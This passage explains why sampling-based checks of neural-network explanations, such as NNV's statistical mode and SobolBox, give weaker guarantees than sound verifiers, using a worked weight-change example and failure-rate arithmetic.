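Some programs in the verification competition use related methods. NNV has a statistical mode that scales better to large networks but gives only probabilistic guarantees. SobolBox tries selected inputs, then searches near the most promising ones. On the 92 queries about networks with two or four inputs, it settled as many as α,β-CROWN. Its developer calls its UNSAT results "high-confidence but unsound" because a counterexample may lie between the points it tried. On networks with 400 to 800 inputs, it returned UNSAT for only 1 of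 the 45 properties that other programs proved.

Sampling can show that an explanation is usually right, but it can't rule out rare failures. In the running example, suppose an update lowers the weight of a from 4 to 2.99. With a = 1, the score is now −0.01 + 2b + c, so {a} is no longer sufficient. The claim fails for only 1 in 40,000 random combinations of b and c, so a sample of 18,445 combinations has a 63 percent chance of including no failures. Someone looking for a failure can find one immediately by setting b and c to 0.

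A claim about an explanation can hold for every input in a sample and still fail many times in use. If it holds for all 18,445 inputs in a random sample, the true failure rate is below about 0.016 percent with 95 percent confidence. At that rate, a system that makes a million decisions a day could still give about 160 people a false explanation every day. If an attacker can choose the inputs, the failure rate on random inputs does not limit how often the explanation fails.
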